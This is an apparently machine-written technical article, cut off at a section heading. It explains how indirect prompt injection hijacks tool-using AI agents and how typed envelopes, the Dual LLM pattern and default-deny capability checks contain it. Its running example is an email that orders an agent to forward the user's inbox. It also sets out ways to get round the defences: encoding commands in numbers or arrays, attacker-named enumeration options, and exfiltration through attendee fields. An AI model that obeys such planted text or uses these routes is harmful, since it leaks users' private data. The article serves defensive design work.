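# Containing prompt injection in tool-using AI agents with typed envelopes and default-deny capability checks

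## How injected text takes control of a tool-using agent

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software agents built around large language models. A third party plants instructions in something the agent is likely to read, such as an email, a web page, or a file, and the agent carries them out while working for its user. The attack is most dangerous against a tool-using agent, which is a language model that runs in a loop and can call functions such as sending mail or editing files. A planted sentence can cause such an agent to leak a record or make a bank transfer.

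Developers have tried to train models to ignore planted instructions and to filter those instructions out before a model reads them. Containment tries to limit what a model can do if it follows planted instructions anyway, on the assumption that both defenses will sometimes fail. Typed envelopes are messages whose fields have declared types that code checks. They restrict what untrusted content can pass to the model that chooses actions. Under default deny, code refuses any action that nobody has explicitly permitted, which restricts what that model can then do. This section describes how an agent behaves without either control.

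### The agent loop

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and produces a continuation. It cannot send an email by itself, but it can write a request that names a tool and its arguments in an agreed format, and the application around the model carries out that request. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, describes the cycle. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools. The model replies with a structured request, and the application extracts the arguments and runs the operation. The application then sends a new request containing the original messages, the model's reply and the tool's output, and the model continues from there. The loop normally ends when the model replies without asking for another tool.

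Every decision therefore depends on one growing text. It begins with the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the programming interface assembles this prompt from the tool definitions, the tool configuration and whatever the developer wrote. The user's request comes next, followed by tool results as they accumulate. In Anthropic's format, each tool result has its own block but is placed inside a message with the user's role.

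In the format OpenAI has published for its open-weight gpt-oss models, the application joins all the messages into one string, which the model continues. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends, and a header gives its role: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. OpenAI ranks the roles for cases where instructions conflict, with system at the top and tool output at the bottom. But no code enforces the ranking, and the model respects it only as far as training has taught it to. Nothing in the format blocks a tool call that the model makes because of a sentence in a low-ranked message.

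*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, contrasts agents with ordinary programs, which can give each kind of input its own isolated entry point. An agent keeps trusted and untrusted input in a single context memory, with separators between the parts, and the model processes it all as one text.

### One email, call by call

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Read this email and, if it is a meeting request, add it to my calendar." The agent has tools for reading mail, sending mail and adding calendar events. The email, from a stranger, proposes a meeting but also contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address.

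The agent's first call reads the email, as the user asked. Code runs the call and appends the full text of the email to the sequence. The model now has to determine whether the email is a meeting request, but the email also contains an order about the inbox. If the model treats that order as part of its task, its second call uses the reading tool again, this time on the rest of the mail. Code runs this call because the request is well formed and the tool is available. The third call uses the sending tool to send the user's messages to the stranger's address. The fourth adds the meeting to the calendar. The agent then correctly tells the user that the meeting is in the calendar.

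The only failure in this run is the agent's choice of calls, which the code had no rule about. Each call has a valid name and valid arguments, and the user gave the agent all three tools. No step involves a software bug or a stolen password.

The failure can also occur without a malicious sender. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated email client running on Phi-3-medium, a small Microsoft model. The user had asked only for a summary, and the model's instructions told it never to act on requests in the emails. One email came from a colleague who was planning a team event and wanted a quick confirmation, and the model issued a call to send it.

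The calendar request is a harder test than a summary because the email is *supposed* to affect what the agent does. Whether an event appears, and at what hour, depends on a stranger's words. The sender therefore has some legitimate influence, and one has to separate it from the attack. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) does this formally, with cases close to this one. In one, an agent plans to send Alice's calendar to a correspondent if his email is a meeting request. His first email is not a meeting request, but it contains an injected order to send the calendar, and the agent obeys. The outcome is still secure in the paper's relative sense, because the correspondent could have obtained the calendar by writing a real meeting request.

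That verdict correctly treats the forwarded inbox as the thing to worry about in the running example, since no honest email would have made the agent forward it. An attacker who tricks the agent into adding an event gains little, because an honest invitation would have done the same.

### Why a planted sentence can pass for the user's

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) writes the basic set-up as $F(p \,\|\, d)$, where a model $F$ receives the prompt $p$ and the data $d$ joined end to end. If $d$ contains an imperative sentence, the model receives it in the same string as the prompt, and whether the model acts on it depends on what the model has learned about such strings.

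One can measure how well a model keeps the two apart. Zverev and colleagues treat a model $g$ as a function of an instruction argument and a data argument. They take a task $s$, some data $d$ and a short probe $x$ that reads like a task of its own, and put the probe first on the data side and then on the instruction side:

$$\mathrm{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,D\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big)\big]$$

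Here $D$ measures how much the two output distributions differ, and the average runs over many triples of task, data and probe. A model that concatenates its arguments scores zero, because the probe has the same effect in either position. For models whose probabilities are hidden, Zverev and colleagues use a simpler test that needs only the output text. For example, the model is asked to classify the sentiment of a paragraph about a product launch that ends with a question about what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question instead of processing it as text. The score counts only the items where the answer word appears when the probe is an instruction, and is the share of those where the word is absent when the probe is data. None of the models they tested reached high separation on 9,160 such items. Prompt engineering and fine-tuning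 either helped little or made the models less useful.

Those models date from 2024, and a behavioural test can't show whether a model mistakes the source of a sentence or recognises it and complies anyway. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined internal activations to address that question. They wrapped identical web text in the markers for different roles and trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations which marker was present. Because the text was identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marker. They then relabelled user-written text in 200 real conversations as tool output. If the markers determined the role the model perceived, the classifier should have classified the text as "tool". Across four models, it gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88 percent and "tool" at most 20 percent.

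Attacks also tend to succeed more often when this internal confusion is greater. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak a file while it summarised a web page, keeping the planted command fixed and varying the wording around it. The attack worked 2 percent of the time when the command registered least as user text and 70 percent when it registered most. The four models whose representations of roles were measured had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so it isn't certain that the largest commercial models represent roles in the same way, though it would be surprising if they no longer had the problem.

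*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for indirect injection against Claude Opus 4.5, a frontier model at the time but since superseded, in coding environments. Attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. The paper describes this as a failure probability that climbs towards certainty, which overstates it a little. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, at least one in a hundred would succeed about 99 percent of the time, so some scenarios were probably much harder to attack than others. Still, an email address that accepts mail from anyone lets an attacker try as many times as they like.

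### From direct to indirect injection

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, when asked to translate a text containing an instruction, would follow the instruction instead of translating the text. The next day, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" and explained that the problem mattered because people were building products by pasting user input into a prewritten prompt. Within days, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that answered posts about remote work, and users got it to make threats against the president.

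That episode was a *direct* injection, because the attacker was the person typing. Direct injection usually lets an attacker manipulate the application but not reach anyone else's mail. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced *indirect* injection, in which someone other than the user supplies the text. They placed instructions in content that an application would retrieve, and demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. Their list of scenarios already included personal assistants that read mail, have access to private data and send mail, as well as email clients that spread an injection from one inbox to the next.

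The user is thus the victim rather than the attacker. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) adds that this changes the economics of an attack, since one poisoned page can reach every user whose application retrieves it. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues had collected by October 2025, 20 dealt with indirect injection.

Neither form is a jailbreak, in which someone tries to get a model past its safety training so that it produces what it would normally refuse. Jacob and colleagues distinguish injection from jailbreaking. The distinction matters in the running example because forwarding mail is an ordinary task for an email agent, and training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't obviously help when the request would be fine coming from the user.

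### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, a weakness of websites that build database queries by joining strings. For example, a site's code might insert a username into a half-finished query. If the username contains code in the query language SQL, the database executes that code. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query, which contains a placeholder for the username. The code supplies the username separately, so the database never interprets it as a command, whatever characters it contains.

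Willison hoped for something similar for language models, with the instruction in one parameter and the data in another. But one GPT-3 variant already accepted separate "instruction" and "input" fields, and attacks through the input field still worked. Four days after naming the attack, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he thought parameterised prompts were extremely difficult to build on current architectures, and perhaps impossible.

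A database parser can use SQL's grammar to decide which characters are commands before it processes the values, but English has no grammar that serves this purpose. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that a language model only ever predicts the next token. He considers comparing prompt injection to SQL injection dangerous because it encourages developers to expect a complete fix. He also warns against blocking known attack phrases, since attackers can rephrase them endlessly.

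Narisetty and colleagues are more willing to compare prompt injection to buffer overflows, SQL injection and cross-site scripting (in which a web page runs code that somebody posted as text). They observe that engineers brought those three older attacks under control by imposing structure rather than by getting better at spotting malicious input.

*ASIDE* (2025) proposes building the distinction between instructions and data into the model itself. A model normally represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding, which is the same whether the token belongs to an instruction or to data. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data, so the same token is represented differently depending on where it came from. Models with this change separate instructions from data better, even without special safety training, which counters the claim that the architecture *cannot* draw the distinction. But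 ASIDE doesn't give the guarantee of a parameterised query, where the database cannot execute a bound value. The model must still learn to act on the clearer signal, so injected instructions succeed less often but can still succeed.

The two camps therefore disagree less than they appear to. Prompt injection has the same cause as SQL injection, but nobody has yet found a way to apply the same fix inside the model. Outside the model, a tool call does have a grammar, consisting of a name and arguments, so code can parse the call and refuse it. Containment relies on this, and it matters all the more because an injected agent can do damage anywhere it has permission to act, while SQL injection, as Brodt and colleagues note, mostly stays within the database.

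### The security ideas behind containment

In older security terms, the email agent is a *confused deputy*, a program that someone with less authority induces to misuse its authority. The stranger cannot read the inbox, but gets the agent, which has access, to read it. David C argues that developers can fix a classical confused deputy, but that language models are "inherently confusable", so the realistic aim is to reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection.

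The deputy in the example is dangerous because its authority is ambient. It can send any message to anyone at any moment, simply because the sending tool exists. Dennis and Van Horn described an alternative in 1966, the *capability*. This is an unforgeable permission which names an object and carries the right to do something with it. Instead of general access to mail, the agent would hold permission to read this one email and to add an event to this one calendar. A sentence in the email might persuade the model to ask for the rest of the inbox, but it could not create the permission. (Some papers on agents use "capability" for a tag that travels with a piece of data and records where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL, a defence by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, does so. A tag that records where a value came from is a provenance label, and the two are worth keeping apart.)

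Permissions have no effect unless something checks them. Anderson's *reference monitor*, from 1972, is a mechanism that tests every access against a policy. The system must always invoke it, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to verify. Narisetty and colleagues use these three requirements as a checklist for agent defences. In an agent, the natural place for the monitor is between the model's request and the code that carries it out. A monitor there fails the first requirement if the agent can reach the mail server by another route, such as a general-purpose command line. The third requirement is hard to meet if a language model writes the policy, because somebody then has to verify the language model. These problems are the reason for requiring an enforced check, which is a test that ordinary code runs outside the model.

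Saltzer and Schroeder set out two principles in 1975 that apply to what the policy should contain. *Least privilege* means that a component gets only the permissions its task needs. Adding a meeting to a calendar doesn't require sending mail, so for this request the agent should have no sending tool. *Fail-safe defaults* means that an action is refused unless a rule permits it, which for tool calls is default deny. With default deny, the developer doesn't have to foresee the attack. A list of forbidden actions would have to cover forwarding the inbox, forwarding it one message at a time, and putting its contents into the calendar invitation. A policy that permits only adding an event blocks all three, provided that this permission doesn't extend to inviting strangers with free text attached.

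David C relays a simple rule from an online discussion: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. In the example, this rule stops the forwarding, since the stranger has no right to the inbox. It also stops the task, since the stranger has no right to write to the user's calendar either. To be useful here, the agent has to use some information from the email in its action. The open design question is what form that information should take, and typed fields are one answer.

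### What the attacker can and cannot do

In the usual threat model, as Narisetty and colleagues describe it, the attacker can write the content of at least one untrusted channel, knows how the system and its defences work, and can keep trying. He can therefore mount an adaptive attack, designed against the particular defence in place, rather than a fixed attack written without regard to it. He cannot alter the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or the code that enforces the defences. In the running example, he writes only the email. The defender wants to protect the integrity of the agent's actions (no mail goes out that the user didn't ask for) and the confidentiality of whatever the agent can read.

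The system prompt and the user's own request are trusted, and everything that arrives through a tool is untrusted. This division is imperfect because users sometimes paste in text from elsewhere. Greshake and colleagues mention an exploit in which a website slips instructions into text that a visitor copies from it. If the visitor then pastes that text into a chatbot, the injected instructions arrive with the user's authority. Wang and colleagues label retrieval databases and training data as only partly trusted for a similar reason, though most papers treat them as trusted.

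Jacob and colleagues also exclude from their threat model attacks that mislead a model with false information without changing its task. For example, a stranger might write that the board meets at three when it meets at two. The message contains no instruction, but an agent that does exactly what its user asked will put the wrong time in the calendar.

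## Typed envelopes and what they let through

For the meeting request, the design must let the proposal through while keeping the rest of the email away from the model that chooses actions. Most solutions build on a pattern Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, seven months after he named prompt injection.

### Two models and a controller

Willison splits the agent's work between two language models. The planner takes the user's request and chooses tool calls, but never receives raw untrusted text. The reader processes untrusted text and has no tools, and Willison assumes it could "go rogue at any moment". The controller is ordinary software that sits between the two models. It runs the tools, calls the reader and stores the results under names such as `$VAR1`. Each name is an opaque reference, so the planner can pass it on but cannot read the stored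 result.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The planner requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores the text as `$VAR1` and gives the planner only the name, so the planner never reads the email. The planner then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the text to the reader and stores the reader's summary as `$VAR2`. Finally, the planner has the controller display `$VAR2` on the user's screen.

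If the email contains an order to forward the inbox, the reader may try to obey it. But the reader's output is only stored as text under a name, and no code treats that text as a tool call. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* states formally that an injection into such an agent cannot add a tool call, but it can make the reader's answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer.

A wrong answer can still do a lot of harm. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, illustrate the Dual LLM pattern with a planner that has the reader find an email address in untrusted text and passes the address, by reference, to the sending tool. Whoever wrote the text can therefore choose the recipient. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes this as a gap between control flow (which operations run) and data flow (which values go into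 them). The Dual LLM pattern protects only the control flow. CaMeL protects the data flow with labels it attaches to data, and Willison, who proposed the Dual LLM pattern, welcomed CaMeL as a fix for a flaw in it.

### When the next step depends on the text

To handle the meeting request, the planner must decide whether to use the calendar tool before any data flows to it. The planner can't read the email, which the controller has stored as `$VAR1`. It can ask the reader whether the email is a meeting request, but the answer comes back as `$VAR2`, which the planner can't read either.

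Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give a definition that identifies the tasks with this problem. Let $D$ be the possible contents of the user's mailbox and other data stores. For particular contents $d$, let $S(d)$ be the set of sequences of tool calls, each ending in a reply to the user, that would complete the task. The task is *data independent* if

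$$\bigcap_{d \in D} S(d) \neq \varnothing,$$

which means that at least one sequence works whatever the data turn out to be. Sending the top three emails to a colleague on Slack is data independent, because the same two calls work for any three emails and the text can travel by reference. The meeting request is *data dependent*. If the email proposes Friday at three, a correct sequence adds an event, and if the email is a newsletter, a correct sequence adds nothing. No fixed list of calls is right in both cases.

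A planner can handle the simplest cases by writing a program in advance. CaMeL's planner does this in a restricted form of Python, and the program can contain a branch that ordinary code takes or skips depending on the hidden answer. For the meeting request, one `if` would be enough. But the planner has to foresee every branch before any model has read the email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies tasks that the Dual LLM pattern cannot solve, in which the untrusted data itself specifies the sequence of actions. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete whatever is due today in a to-do app. Negotiating a meeting time by email is somewhat easier, but the planner still has to see the other person's suggestions to compare them with the calendar and decide what to offer next.

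### Four types that may cross

Willison's original post contained an exception to the rule that nothing from the reader reaches the planner. If the reader sorts text into a fixed set of categories, code can confirm that its output is one of those categories and pass it on. Jacob and colleagues turn this exception into a general design, which they call type-directed privilege separation. The reader may send the planner only integers, floating-point numbers, Booleans (true or false) and enumerations (a choice from a finite list). If the agent needs free text, the planner receives an opaque reference to it instead of the text itself.

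Jacob and colleagues argue that giving a language model a command takes some free text. Integers and floating-point numbers contain no words. A Boolean has two possible values, and the designer planned for both. The options in an enumeration do contain words, but the designer wrote and vetted them in advance, so an attacker can select an option but can't compose one. They also let the reader combine several values in an array or object, provided that each field has a permitted type and arrays stay below a small maximum length. They call the combined message a *handoff*.

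"Typed envelope" is a descriptive name for these messages, not a standard term. In email, "envelope" means the addressing information that mail servers use for delivery, and in cryptography a digital envelope is an encrypted message packaged with its encrypted key. Neither kind of envelope restricts what the message can contain.

However, an integer with enough digits can encode a sentence, and a capable planner might decode it. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of arrays because of such decoding attacks, but their list of types puts no limit on the size of an integer. In their shopping agent, though, the reader converts each product review into two integers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance, and the agent uses the median of each. Costa and colleagues rank types by how much information they can carry, with Booleans below enumerations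 and enumerations below strings. By that measure, an unbounded integer belongs with strings, so a careful designer would give every number a range.

Jacob and colleagues enforce the schema with structured outputs, a feature that most model providers support. One way to implement this is constrained decoding, in which the software rules out any token that would break the schema as the model writes each one. A manipulated reader therefore can't write a sentence where the schema requires a number. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* says that responses will always follow the supplied schema and that developers don't need to validate them. That is reasonable advice for avoiding formatting errors, but when the schema is also the security boundary, the controller should still check the output. The check takes a few lines of code, and a mistake would let untrusted text reach the planner.

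The controller also has to handle failures safely. A reader might refuse the task and explain why, or return a value that the check rejects. If the controller forwards the explanation, or an error message that quotes the rejected value, free text reaches the planner. The controller should tell the planner only that no valid envelope arrived.

### Where the design fits among the known patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns that share the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action. Some of the patterns suit the meeting request better than others.

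| Pattern | How it restricts untrusted text | Result for the meeting request |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from predefined actions and never sees their results | The agent can't find out whether the email proposes a meeting |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of calls before it reads any untrusted data | The agent must commit to the calendar call in advance |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools processes each document and returns a constrained value | Works if the value can express a time |
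| Dual LLM | The planner sees only references or constrained output from the reader | Works if the planner can see constrained output |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Works for cases the program anticipates |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model handles results | Doesn't help, because the injection is in the email |

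Type-directed privilege separation is the Dual LLM pattern with constrained output. Willison had already allowed validated categories to return to the planner in 2023, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest, for example, checking that the output is a number. Jacob and colleagues are therefore not quite right that earlier methods of this family let no context return. They add an explicit list of types, a way to combine them into larger messages, and three working agents. The fixed attacks they tried on these agents all failed.

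Costa and colleagues' FIDES, a Microsoft system, also lets a planner see Boolean and enumerated answers, but they left constrained decoding out of the version they evaluated because most tasks in their benchmark didn't need it. *MAS-Guard* (2026) uses a version of FIDES with this restriction as a baseline. That version's planner can see only bounded Boolean or enumerated values, while longer results stay behind references until final delivery.

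### The envelope for the meeting request

The calendar agent that Jacob and colleagues built provides most of what the running example needs. Their calendar covers one week, Sunday to Saturday, with one-hour slots between 8:00 and 17:00. That makes nine slots a day and 63 in total. The reader returns an array of suggested slots and an opaque reference to a description of the meeting. For a single invitation, one slot is enough:

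| Field | What it can contain | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| `slot` | "No meeting" or one of the 63 slots | The planner |
| `description` | An opaque reference to text | The calendar tool, which opens it |

When the planner requests the email, the controller now stores the text and returns a reference. The planner then has the reader fill in the envelope. The reader receives the entire email, including the order to forward the inbox. The controller checks that `slot` has one of the 64 permitted values, stores the description separately, and gives the planner the slot and the name of the reference. If the slot is "Friday 15:00", the planner calls the calendar tool with both, and the controller inserts the description when the tool runs. The order to forward the inbox never reaches the planner, which is the only model that could have carried it out.

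Costa and colleagues handle an almost identical task with two queries to the reader. The first returns a Boolean to the planner indicating whether there is a meeting request. The second extracts the details, which go to the calendar tool by reference. This planner receives less untrusted information, but it can't check whether the proposed time clashes with another meeting, because it never receives the time.

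With 63 slots and "no meeting", the planner can receive 64 possible values. Since $\log_2 64 = 6$, the envelope carries at most 6 bits, however long the email is. A single character of plain ASCII text takes 7. The limit applies to each envelope, so ten emails can deliver up to 60 bits to a planner that handles them in one conversation. Starting each request with a fresh planner prevents these bits from accumulating across requests.

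The schema's obvious drawback is that nobody can propose half past six in the evening or a day next month. Offering half-hour slots around the clock for a year would fix this. With 17,520 slots and a "no meeting" option, the planner would receive only slightly more than 14 bits, and every slot would still be a date and time in a format the designer chose.

It also matters whether the attacker can use the available bits to write something the planner understands. For coding agents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having the reader convert untrusted documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, for example with names of at most 30 characters. A 30-character name of letters, digits and underscores can carry roughly 180 bits and can also spell out a short command in English. They claim only that an injection is unlikely to survive strict formatting, a weaker assurance than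 a list of dates provides.

### What the sender can still choose

The stranger can still choose which of the 64 values arrives. The email might openly propose Friday at three, or it might propose Tuesday and contain an injection that makes the reader return Friday. The controller's check accepts "Friday 15:00" in either case because it is a valid slot. With only one email involved, the injection gives the stranger almost no advantage over an honest invitation.

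This changes if the reader processes messages from several people together. In Costa and colleagues' version of the task, the agent looks for a meeting request in the user's top three emails, and the reader receives all three at once. A malicious email could hide a colleague's genuine request by making the reader report that there is no meeting, which an honest email from a stranger couldn't do. The map-reduce pattern avoids the problem by giving each document its own reader. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that searches files for invoices. A malicious file can make its reader mark it as an invoice, but it can't affect how the agent treats other files.

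Limiting the information in a message doesn't limit how much damage it can do. If an email could set a field to "approve payment" or "reject payment", one bit would be enough to steal money. *APPA* (2026) makes this point about its own mechanism for restricting replies to a closed set of values. Checking that a value belongs to the set doesn't make it trustworthy, so somebody has to decide separately whether the system should trust it.

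*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a formal language for describing agents, includes an explicit `endorse` operation for this decision. In one example, the reader sorts an email into one of a fixed set of categories, and the agent uses the category as the subject line of an outgoing message. The category comes from an untrusted email, so it is labeled untrusted and the sending tool would reject it. The programmer therefore maps the reader's answer to a small set of values and endorses the result. In the running example, the equivalent decision is to let a stranger's proposal determine when an event appears in the user's calendar. Making the decision explicit at least forces the developer to consider what each value can trigger.

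### What weakens an envelope

The simplest way to weaken an envelope is to add a free-text field. For example, a developer might add a `notes` string so the planner can handle unusual requests. Any text is a valid string, so an envelope containing the whole injection can now pass validation and reach the planner. A length limit helps only a little, since commands can be short. A schema that permits undeclared fields has the same weakness. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends enumerations, fixed schemas and required field names to eliminate free-form channels between the steps of a workflow. Enumerations do eliminate them, but a fixed schema still leaves a channel open if it contains a free-text string field.

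An enumeration also stops being safe if the attacker supplies its options. Suppose the planner must choose which of an email's attachments to save, and the application builds the list of options from their file names. The sender chose those names and can put a command in one of them, which the check will accept as a valid option. A number would be safer. In the bug-fixing agent that Jacob and colleagues built, the reader identifies a suspicious file by its position in a sorted list of the project's files, and code converts that position back into a file path. This works as long as outsiders can't name files in the project. For the attachments, the planner should receive only the number, with opaque references in place of the names.

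Long arrays let an attacker combine many harmless values into a message. If the envelope allowed up to three suggested slots, the number of possible messages would be

$$1 + 63 + 63^2 + 63^3 = 254{,}080,$$

or slightly less than 18 bits. With a hundred slots, it could carry almost 600 bits, enough for about 75 characters of ordinary text. The planner would have to decode the sequence *and* obey the result, which makes the attack much harder than a planted sentence. Jacob and colleagues don't say how long an array can safely be. The answer presumably depends on the planner, and a more capable model may be better at recognising a code.

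An opaque reference protects the planner only until the planner reads the text behind it. FIDES lets its planner read that text with an `inspect` tool, but the text's untrusted label then applies to the planner's whole context and restricts which tools it can use afterwards. Without such a restriction, instructions injected into the text can influence the planner's tool calls, just as they can in an ordinary agent that reads untrusted emails.

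An agent can also open a reference by accident, long after the original task. In the running example, the description ends up in a calendar event. If the user later asks an agent to summarise the week, and that agent reads event descriptions while it has access to tools, the injection reaches it through the user's own calendar. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this possibility for a booking assistant, and one of their designs hides event descriptions from the agent when it looks up free times. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, uses the term *trust inheritance* for the general problem of one component accepting another's output without checking it independently. To prevent it here, the calendar would have to store a provenance label with the description, and later agents would have to treat the text as untrusted.

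Finally, a reader with access to private information can leak it. Jacob and colleagues place no restrictions on what the reader may see, on the grounds that it can't choose actions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives a counterexample for agents that send the reader's text to someone else. An injected reader copies the user's private notes into a reply. The planner, which never saw the injection, follows its instructions, and the agent sends the reply.

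The calendar agent that Jacob and colleagues built avoids this leak because its reader sees only the email thread and a separate model writes the replies. Constrained values can also leak information, though more slowly. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives another example, in which the plan sends a 1 or a 0 depending on the reader's answer. An attacker who makes that answer depend on the notes learns something about them. The reader in the running example should therefore receive only the email.

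### Envelopes that no code enforces

A message can look like a typed envelope without restricting anything. For example, a structured message might have a `source` field containing "external email", a `trusted` field set to false, and a `body` field containing the email's full text. Every field has a declared type, and the message passes validation. But if the application then gives the message to a model with tools, and no code outside the model acts on the `trusted` field, that field is only an advisory label. *MAS-Guard* includes a simple version of this idea among its comparison defences, which wraps inputs in text marking them as untrusted data.

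A developer can test whether the `trusted` field enforces anything by changing it to true and checking whether any code behaves differently. If the only change is in what the model reads, the field enforces nothing. In the meeting envelope, by contrast, removing "Friday 15:00" from the permitted slots prevents the planner from receiving that value, whatever the reader writes.

Cryptographic signatures are a less obvious case because code does check them. *Prompt Fencing* (2025) proposes signed boundaries around the segments of a prompt and a gateway to verify the signatures. This can stop an attacker from passing off a segment as the developer's. But a valid signature on a segment containing a stranger's email shows only that the application labeled it that way. The email's text still reaches the model, and the label protects the user only if the model acts on it. To enforce the label, code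 would have to keep the text away from the planner or refuse tool calls that depend on it.

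## Default-deny capability checks on tool calls

A capability check limits what the planner's tool calls can do, even when the envelope fails to limit what a stranger can pass to the planner. If a developer adds a free-text field to the envelope and the whole injection reaches the planner, the planner may well generate a call to forward the inbox, but ordinary code determines whether that call runs.

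### The algorithm

When the user makes a request, the agent hasn't yet read anything from a stranger, so a policy based only on that request can't contain anything a stranger wrote. Code checks every later tool call against this policy and refuses any call that no rule permits.

```
policy = derive_permissions(user_request, tool_definitions)
# The agent has read no untrusted content yet.

repeat:
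    call = planner(context)
    if call is a final answer: return it

    allowed = false
    for rule in policy:
        if rule.tool == call.tool
           and rule permits the value of every argument
           and rule permits the origin of every argument:
            allowed = true

    if allowed: add the result of run(call), with its origin, to context
    else:       add "call refused" to context
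```

The check denies calls by default because `allowed` starts as false. A rule must also list each argument it permits, so a call to a permitted tool fails if it includes an unlisted argument.

The loop helps only if every call goes through it and the code can stop a call before it runs. A hook that only observes tool calls is therefore not enough, as Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev point out in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which presents CapScope, a check for coding agents.

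A refused call doesn't have to end the task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives each rule one of three responses to a blocked call: stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message to the agent. The default is the error message, which includes the reason for the refusal, the user's task and an instruction to try something else.

### Four attempts on the calendar

For the meeting request, the policy could look like this:

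| Tool | Argument | Permitted value | Permitted origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_email` | `message` | The email the user selected | The user's request |
| `add_event` | `calendar` | The user's own calendar | The user's account |
| `add_event` | `slot` | One of the 63 slots | The envelope |
| `add_event` | `description` | An opaque reference | The envelope |

It has no rule for the sending tool, and no rule mentions attendees. Suppose an injected planner now tries everything the stranger wants.

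Suppose an agent reads an email the user selected, and the email contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox. The agent first tries to read the other messages, but the capability check blocks the call because the reading rule covers only the selected email. It then tries to send mail, and the check blocks that call too because no rule names the sending tool. Neither result depends on detecting the injection, so rewording it would not get either call through.

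Next, the planner tries to add an event with an outsider as an attendee. Calendar services typically send attendees an invitation, so this field can carry information out of the user's account much as an email can. The tool is the one the user wanted and the slot is valid, but the rule doesn't permit any attendees, so the code refuses the call. A check on tool names alone would have allowed it. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) calls this within-tool hijacking and gives the example of a payment sent through the right tool to the wrong account.

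The rule also blocks some legitimate invitations. If a colleague proposes a meeting with two other people and the planner copies their names into the event, the call fails. The planner then has to retry without attendees, or the agent has to ask the user.

The third attempt adds an event at a false time, and it succeeds because the slot is one of the 63 permitted values and came from the envelope, as the rule requires. The user asked for the time in the email without knowing it, so the request contains nothing that code could check the time against.

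A misleading description also passes, because the rule permits an opaque reference from the envelope and the code doesn't interpret the text behind it. The stranger might write that the meeting replaces another one, or give a false phone number for joining it. Judging whether the text is misleading would take a person or another model, which would have to read the stranger's text.

Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, limit their checks in the same way. Their design checks recipients, participants, accounts and amounts but leaves message text unconstrained, and they acknowledge that an injection can still change times.

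### Tracking values through a program

Enforcing the last column of the policy requires tracking where each value came from. This is hard when a language model writes the values, because a planner that has read both the request and the email writes its arguments as new text, with no record of which input it used.

CaMeL avoids the problem because its planner writes the whole program in advance. For the meeting request, the program might be:

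```
email = read_email(selected_email)
meeting = ask_reader(email, meeting_envelope)
if meeting.slot != "no meeting":
    add_event(own_calendar, meeting.slot, meeting.description)
```

Narisetty and colleagues describe a custom interpreter that runs the program and, when a value reaches a tool call, checks the value's tags for its source and who may read it. The interpreter can therefore determine that `meeting.slot` came from the email and that `own_calendar` didn't, regardless of how the reader produced its answer.

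Forwarding the inbox now fails earlier, because the program contains no call to the sending tool and the email can't add one. The program doesn't pass any attendees either. If the planner had written `meeting.attendees` into the last line, the interpreter would still have recorded that those addresses came from the email, and a policy could block them for that reason. The false time and the misleading description get through because the program is supposed to copy them.

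The permitted readers matter more when a request involves sending something. If the user asks the agent to send a manager a summary of the inbox, the interpreter can check whether the manager is allowed to read every message used in the summary.

CaMeL's policy has two parts. The planner's program determines which calls can occur, and data-flow rules written by developers determine which values can be passed to them. Only the program is specific to the user's request.

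### Labels and Biba's rule

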